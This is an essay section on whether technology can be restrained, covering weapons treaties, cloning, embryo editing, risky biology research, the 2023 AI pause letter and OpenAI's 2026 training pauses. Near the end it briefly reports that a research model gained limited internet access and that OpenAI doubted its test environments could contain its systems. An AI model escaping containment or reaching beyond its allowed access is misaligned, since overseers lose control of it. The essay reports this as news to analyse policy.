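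Becker's point about choice is harder to answer, because so much of the recent growth came from spending. At the end of 2025, buyers were spending about $240 billion a year on AI chips. Another 16-fold rise would take that to nearly $4 trillion, about an eighth of the American economy. Investors and governments would have to keep agreeing to pay, and would probably refuse well before then unless AI was already earning enough to cover the cost.

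## What has been restrained since 2000, and what has not

The inevitability thesis covers only useful technologies, so it is not refuted when investors stop funding one that loses money. A better test is to look for technologies that people could have built and somebody wanted, but hardly anyone went on to build. There have been several in biology since 2000. But first, here are the two best attempts to explain why there should be none.

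### Inventions that arrive together

In *Convergence*, a chapter of *What Technology Wants*, Kelly (2010) gathered evidence that inventors keep reaching the same result at about the same time. Alexander Bell and Elisha Gray applied to patent the telephone on the same day in 1876. Historians count 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison. In a 1974 survey of 1,718 American researchers, 62 percent said someone had anticipated their work at least once. During the Second World War, six teams in four countries, working in secret, each derived the formula for the critical mass of a chain reaction.

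Heilbroner had made the general point in 1967, but Kelly added numbers from prehistory. He compared the order in which 53 inventions had arisen independently in three regions: Africa, western Eurasia, and east Asia and Australia. The correlation between the regions was 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. For the inventions that people in the Americas also made, it was 0.85. These correlations are high, but the list left out anything that only one region invented, so they show that shared inventions tend to come in the same order, not that every society would have invented everything.

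Kelly also relied on the psychologist Dean Simonton, who collected 1,546 cases and counted the discoverers in each. The counts followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern of rare chance events, and Kelly took this as a sign that individual inventors are replaceable. But a Poisson distribution also predicts how many possible discoveries nobody makes. If the average is one discoverer for each, 26 percent will have two or more, 37 percent exactly one, and 37 percent none.

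Kelly conceded that only the general concept of an invention is inevitable, and that its form depends on people and circumstances. His wartime example suggests he should have conceded more. Six teams found the formula, but only two used it in their experiments, and only one built a bomb during the war. *Progression of the Inevitable* (2009), an earlier version of the chapter, has a similar story about the transistor. Two German physicists at a Westinghouse laboratory in Paris invented it two months after Bell Labs, but Westinghouse saw no market for it in France and closed the laboratory.

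Danny Hillis, who had once told Joy that people would get used to robots, described invention to Kelly as a funnel. Perhaps 10,000 people think of a possibility, 1,000 see how it might work, 100 settle the details, ten build something that works, and one gets the world to adopt it. The later stages need money, staff and often permission, all of which governments can withhold. So although simultaneous invention is good evidence that silencing one inventor achieves nothing, it is weak evidence that a rule would fail if it applied to everyone trying to build the invention.

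In The Technium, Kelly separated two meanings of "inevitable". In the trivial sense, almost any technology is inevitable, because some tinkerer will eventually build it once. In the substantial sense, an inevitable technology comes into general use, and Kelly thought few do. Which sense matters depends on whether a single case could be a catastrophe, as it could with an engineered plague but not with a cloned child.

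He was less careful about bans. For *The Futility of Prohibition* he looked for large-scale bans on technologies over the past 1,000 years, found about 40, and plotted how long each had lasted. The more recent ones were shorter, and he concluded that bans only delay technologies. But he plotted only bans that had ended. A ban imposed in 1500 could have lasted up to five centuries and still appear on his chart, while one imposed in 1970 could appear only if it had ended within a few decades. Recent bans would therefore look shorter even if most modern bans were still in force.

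### When competition decides

The political scientist Allan Dafoe offered a better explanation in 2015. Ellul and others had written about technology as if it developed by itself. Later historians studied particular inventions, saw only people arguing over rival designs, and rejected determinism. Dafoe thought both views were right, but at different scales. People in a workshop make real choices, but over centuries and across whole societies, competition eliminates groups whose choices leave them weaker.

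In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Dafoe said that technology opens a door and "it's military economic competition that forces us through". When a new technique gives one group an advantage, the others must adopt it or lose resources to that group, and this can happen even if nobody benefits on balance. He gave the example of farming, which probably made the typical person less healthy for thousands of years. But farmers could feed more people from the same land than hunters could, so they had more people to fight for it.

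Dafoe's mechanism works only when a technology makes its users richer or militarily stronger, rivals are close enough to exploit that strength, and no agreement or authority can cancel the advantage. Tokugawa Japan could do without better guns as long as it had no such rivals. His theory is more useful than Kelly's because it predicts where restraint should fail and where it could last.

Some critics say that talk of inevitable AI takes away citizens' power to choose. Dafoe replied that people who want to shape history need a realistic model of it, or they will waste their effort where resistance is strongest. This is sound advice, but he gave it as a director at Google DeepMind, one of the companies whose competition creates the pressure to keep up. A company that believes it must keep up adds to that pressure on the others.

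Competition does not always favour speed, either. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, modelled a race in which safety research leaks from one laboratory to its rival. In a simplified version of one of her examples, a machine built without any safety work turns out badly 14 percent of the time, and a safe machine in the rival's hands does so 5 percent of the time, because the rival may use it foolishly. The rival spends nothing on safety. If the first laboratory also spends nothing, the risk is 14 percent whoever wins. If it spends everything on safety, it is sure to lose the race, but half of its work carries over to the rival's machine and the risk falls to 9.5 percent.

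The careful laboratory does better by losing the race, but this result depends on the rival using the research, and nobody knows the real numbers. Grace concluded only that people should not assume they are in an arms race before doing the calculation.

### The footnotes of history

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected cases in which people held back from developing or using a technology. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) opens with Joy's question of whether relinquishment is possible. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a weapon that would have scattered radioactive material. A treaty ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. Edward Teller's proposed 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. States started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes,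 and abandoned most of them. Maas has also compiled a longer list of about 160 candidate cases.

He argued that people underestimate restraint because abandoned technologies leave few traces. Histories of the Cold War describe the hydrogen bomb but barely mention cancelled weapons. Later readers may also conclude that a cancelled project could never have worked, even though the people who cancelled it thought it could.

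The opposite bias is also possible, since anyone looking for restraint will also find ideas that were dropped simply because they were bad. Giving up a bomb too heavy to deliver to any sensible target took little restraint. Nuclear-powered aircraft were dangerous, but they were also enormously expensive, and long-range missiles could do the same job. Maas lists an American plan to relay radio signals off a belt of copper needles in orbit. The Air Force put needles into orbit in 1963, but then found that communications satellites worked better. He also suggests that early electric cars lost popularity because buyers thought petrol engines more masculine, though their poor batteries seem enough to explain it. Maas admits that motives are hard to untangle, and claims only that fear of the risks, a treaty or public pressure was decisive in a few cases.

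Grace avoided part of this problem by listing technologies with obvious value. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year. Even without a ban, demand can fail to produce an invention. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. These examples count against the idea of an irresistible economic force, but they don't make a case for restraint, since both delays probably led to a great many deaths.

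Penicillin was delayed but eventually arrived, which fits Kelly's rule that bans and obstacles only postpone a technology. In other cases people redirected their effort to related work. In the early 1990s the Pentagon's research agency ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and moved the money to applied computing, such as simulations of nuclear explosions. Permanent renunciation is much rarer, and only permanent renunciation refutes the inevitability thesis outright. Yet a delay or a change of direction can be enough for someone like Bostrom, who wanted only to change the order in which technologies arrive.

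### Germ weapons and nerve gas

Governments that joined the Biological Weapons Convention agreed never to develop, make or stockpile germ weapons. The convention took effect in 1975, and almost 190 states now belong to it.

The Soviet government helped sponsor the treaty and broke it from the start. In 1973 it began to set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories, and at its height the whole weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people. Soviet officials apparently did not believe that the Americans had stopped. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

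The Soviet program is the strongest case for the inevitability thesis in the history of arms control. The Soviet Union had promised to stop, but competition, or just the suspicion of it, kept the work going. The program is also evidence against the view that states gave up germ weapons only because they were useless, since Soviet planners clearly thought otherwise. But the same history shows how much depends on inspection. Negotiators spent six years on an inspection system for the convention, until the United States rejected their draft in July 2001. American officials said it would expose drug companies' secrets and still not catch cheats, two problems Joy had named the year before.

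That autumn someone posted anthrax to journalists and senators, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's own biodefence laboratory, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. Some experts still doubt that conclusion. If the FBI was right, the attacker got his skills and material from a programme meant for protection, which is awkward for those in the debate of 2000 who trusted in defence.

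The convention remains in force despite these failures. No government admits to having germ weapons, though the US State Department judges that Russia and North Korea maintain programmes. No army is known to have used them on a large scale since Japan did in China before 1945. Most armed forces appear to have stopped relying on them. The treaty requires more than that, but someone who believed in 1969 that technology could not be stopped would have predicted far less restraint.

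The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, does have inspectors. In July 2023 they confirmed that its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. That did not cover undeclared stocks. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and international investigators found that its forces used sarin again in 2017. In 2018, according to the British government, Russian military intelligence used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Inspection made cheating smaller and more secretive but did not end it. That is a good result for nerve gas, which kills only where someone releases it, but the same level of cheating could do more harm with anything that spreads by itself.

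### Cloned and edited children

Scottish researchers announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and many people expected a cloned child within a few years. Dozens of countries banned cloning people. The United Nations could agree only on a non-binding declaration in 2005, which 84 states supported and 34 opposed. The US Congress never passed a ban, because senators could not agree whether it should also cover cloned embryos for research. In December 2002 a company linked to a religious sect said it had produced a cloned baby, but it never offered proof, and nobody has since shown that a cloned person exists.

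For almost thirty years, people seem to have refrained from cloning humans, even though the technique is well known and no worldwide law forbids it. One reason is that cloning works badly. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, they implanted 79 embryos made from fetal cells in 21 surrogate mothers and got two healthy babies. Trying this with women would cause many miscarriages and probably produce sick infants. Few people want a clone anyway, since would-be parents have other treatments.

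But cloning continued to develop where customers wanted it and the law allowed it. Companies clone dogs for grieving owners, and in 2016 the polo player Adolfo Cambiaso won a championship match riding six clones of the same mare. The contrast suggests that disapproval helped restrain human cloning, though the incentive to clone people was fairly weak. This restraint is also consistent with Dafoe's conditions, since a state that cloned its citizens would gain no advantage over its neighbours for at least twenty years, and perhaps none after that.

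Gene editing tempts people more, because it might spare a child a disease or, eventually, offer an advantage. At a summit in December 2015, three years after researchers had published CRISPR, a cheap editing method, scientists declared it irresponsible to alter embryos for pregnancy until the method was safe and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV, although doctors already had a simple way to stop a father passing on the virus. He had worked largely in secret and evidently hoped to be celebrated as a pioneer. His colleagues condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years.

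His breach of the rule led others to strengthen it. China added the offence to its criminal code, and 18 scientists from seven countries called for a worldwide moratorium. In 2019 a Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, said he would edit embryos to prevent deafness, but health officials called this premature and he did not go ahead. Apart from a third child from He's experiment, no birth of an edited baby has been confirmed since. Grace found the case striking because so many countries had held back without any explicit agreement, even though the technology might make them more competitive.

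The restraint on embryo editing is still only a delay, and the pressure to end it is growing. Most of the scientists who called for a moratorium wanted a fixed period, after which each country could decide for itself. In May 2025 three professional bodies in cell and gene therapy asked for a ten-year moratorium. That year an American company, Preventive, raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. Its backers include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Under a rule that Congress has renewed in every budget since 2015, American regulators may not consider an application for a clinical trial of embryo editing, so the company might have to look abroad. Stock had predicted in 2002 that patients would travel to avoid national bans.

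### Flu experiments and mirror bacteria

Kurzweil told Congress in 2003 that he would rule out paying for work to make flu germs more destructive. In 2011 two teams led by respected virologists, both with US government money, altered a deadly bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to learn which mutations might start a pandemic. After an outcry, flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. The US government suspended funding for a wider class of work from October 2014 to December 2017, and President Trump ordered another suspension in May 2025. Each time the researchers or their sponsors meant to resume once there were better rules. It was easy to pause the work of a few hundred specialists who depended on public grants, but hard to stop it for good, because they believed that it saved lives.

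Scientists acted much earlier on mirror-image bacteria. Many of life's molecules can exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, and living things use only one of the two. Chemists can already make some of the opposite versions, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Biologists could in principle one day build a whole bacterium from mirrored parts. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such an organism might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and that the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, and asked researchers not to create one and funders not to pay for the work unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. Some of them had given up their own efforts to create mirror cells.

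This is close to the fine-grained relinquishment that Kurzweil recommended in 2000, because it rules out one organism but still allows the useful molecules. Nobody is known to have violated it, but that is weak evidence of restraint so far, because nobody could yet have made the organism. Restraint will be harder once chemists doing legitimate work on mirrored drugs have made most of the parts.

Mirror bacteria would take a long time to develop, with an uncertain payoff and little to sell in the meantime. Maas found the same pattern in several older cases of restraint. He also thought restraint was easier when a single institution owned the technology or the public disliked it. In 2022 he judged that AI lacked these features or had them only weakly. Several companies can build a slightly better language model and earn money from it at once.

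### The letter of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days before. The letter called on governments to impose a pause if the laboratories did not stop quickly. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern neural-network research, and Elon Musk.

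Kurzweil declined to sign the letter. He wrote on his website that the criterion "more powerful than GPT-4" was too vague to be practical, and that those who paused might fall far behind companies or nations that did not. He preferred narrower measures that would leave research in medicine, education and energy untouched. Both objections were consistent with his reply to Joy 23 years earlier. He was right to expect that some would not pause, as no leading laboratory paused. Musk himself had registered a new AI company, xAI, thirteen days before the letter appeared. Rivals took about a year to release models clearly better than GPT-4, but they spent that year building them.

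Yudkowsky refused to sign for the opposite reason. He wrote in *Time* that six months was far too little, and called for an indefinite worldwide halt, with a limit on how much computing power anyone could use for training and a willingness to destroy data centres that exceeded it. In 2001 he had thought a ban hopeless because it would have to stop a lone hacker in a basement. By 2023 training a leading model took tens of thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so compliance with a ban had become much easier to check, although the companies it would restrict had also become far richer.

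Governments have used chip restrictions to slow AI in other countries rather than their own. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. These restrictions were legally binding, unlike anything the letter's signatories achieved, and Chinese developers complained of a shortage for years. But commercial pressure weakened them, and in December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip in return for a quarter of the revenue.

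### The accelerationists

Others answered the letter by demanding faster AI development. A movement called effective accelerationism had begun online the year before. Its best-known voice was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted as "Beff Jezos". He argued from thermodynamics that the universe favours civilisations that capture and use ever more energy, and that people should help this process along. In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in which he named Kurzweil, Kelly and von Neumann among his "patron saints". He wrote that slowing AI would let people die whom AI could have saved, and called this a form of murder.

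The argument about lives is More's from 2000, and it has the same strengths and gaps. The manifesto's attitude to Kurzweil's law is new. Andreessen called for deliberately propelling technology to make sure that the law of accelerating returns is fulfilled. But if the law needs a campaign to come true, it describes what some people want, and others can campaign against it. The accelerationists evidently believed that regulators might succeed in slowing the technology, or they would have had no reason to write. Andreessen's firm was also a large investor in AI companies, so it had a good deal to lose if regulators did succeed.

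Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, suggested a compromise that November. He wanted to speed up technologies that favour defence, such as vaccines and secure software, and to be much more careful with the rest. Bostrom had already proposed the same idea, which he called differential technological development.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The signatories, eventually more than 100,000, included Bengio, his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon. It dropped the earlier appeal's six-month period and comparison with GPT-4. This made the demand simpler but put off the difficulty Kurzweil had pointed to, because nobody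 can be sure before a training run whether it will produce a superintelligence. Each company could carry on and truthfully say that it had not built one yet. The statement had no legal force, and no leading developer changed course because of it.

### OpenAI stops, twice

OpenAI, a frontier AI company, paused some of its training in 2026 in response to an incident rather than a petition. After a July breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI concluded that it could not rely on isolated test environments alone to contain its own systems. On 18 August it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

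According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold, as did many jobs involving Astra, a model that might have critical hacking abilities. The company reported significant costs and delays, and its new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covered. However, smaller training runs continued, and only OpenAI could decide when to restart the largest one.

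OpenAI's rivals did not follow. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic said it had no need to slow down, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* describes Meta as doing the opposite of OpenAI. Anthropic may have been right about its own safeguards, but OpenAI now carried a burden that its competitors did not, the situation Kurzweil had warned about in 2023.

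Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that in early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he hoped the whole industry would slow down. Willison (2026) quotes him as writing that "the idea of racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes. In the same passage, Pachocki said the world would need powerful AI to defend itself against dangerous AI, so he was not proposing to stop altogether.

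A few days later Altman told his staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) thought agreement might be hard to reach, and noted that OpenAI had also stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it was short of computing power. A company with such a shortage gives up less by postponing a training run, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much OpenAI gave up by being cautious.

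OpenAI then paused on its own again, from 20 September to 1 October, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before staff can use a research model and another before its public release. It also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI says these rules slow its releases, which is a more lasting restraint than an eleven-day pause. But the rules are the company's own, a committee of its own foundation oversees them, and OpenAI can relax them if it falls behind.

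### Promises between rivals

By the autumn of 2026 governments and companies were at least discussing joint restraint. On 29 September leading AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Competition is unlikely to undermine these promises, since all six companies bear similar costs and none has to build anything more slowly. But because it doesn't require them to slow down, the accord would not have prevented anything that worried the signatories of the 2023 letter.

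Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", without saying what these were, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI under human control. Voice of America reported that the US Treasury secretary said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but this did not appear in any written statement after the meeting. Peterson had told Congress in 2003 that if law-abiding countries held back, others would take the lead. Talks between the two strongest rivals are the obvious way to address that problem. So far they have produced a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, but no limit that either side could check.

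OpenAI made the most specific proposal. The company had already said that it would press for international rules on when and how development should slow or stop. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that laboratories agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. They offered Pachocki's idea of using perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and falls as its predictions improve.

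A shared number would partly answer Kurzweil's complaint about vagueness, and a limit that applied to everyone would remove the penalty for being first to stop. Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that limiting it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. Companies could then keep to the limit and still compete through reinforcement learning, so the agreement would redirect their competition without slowing it.

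As of 5 December 2026, no laboratory had accepted such a limit, and no country's law imposed one. The European Union's AI Act is binding and allows officials to have a dangerous model withdrawn from the European market, but it sets no upper limit on what a company may train.
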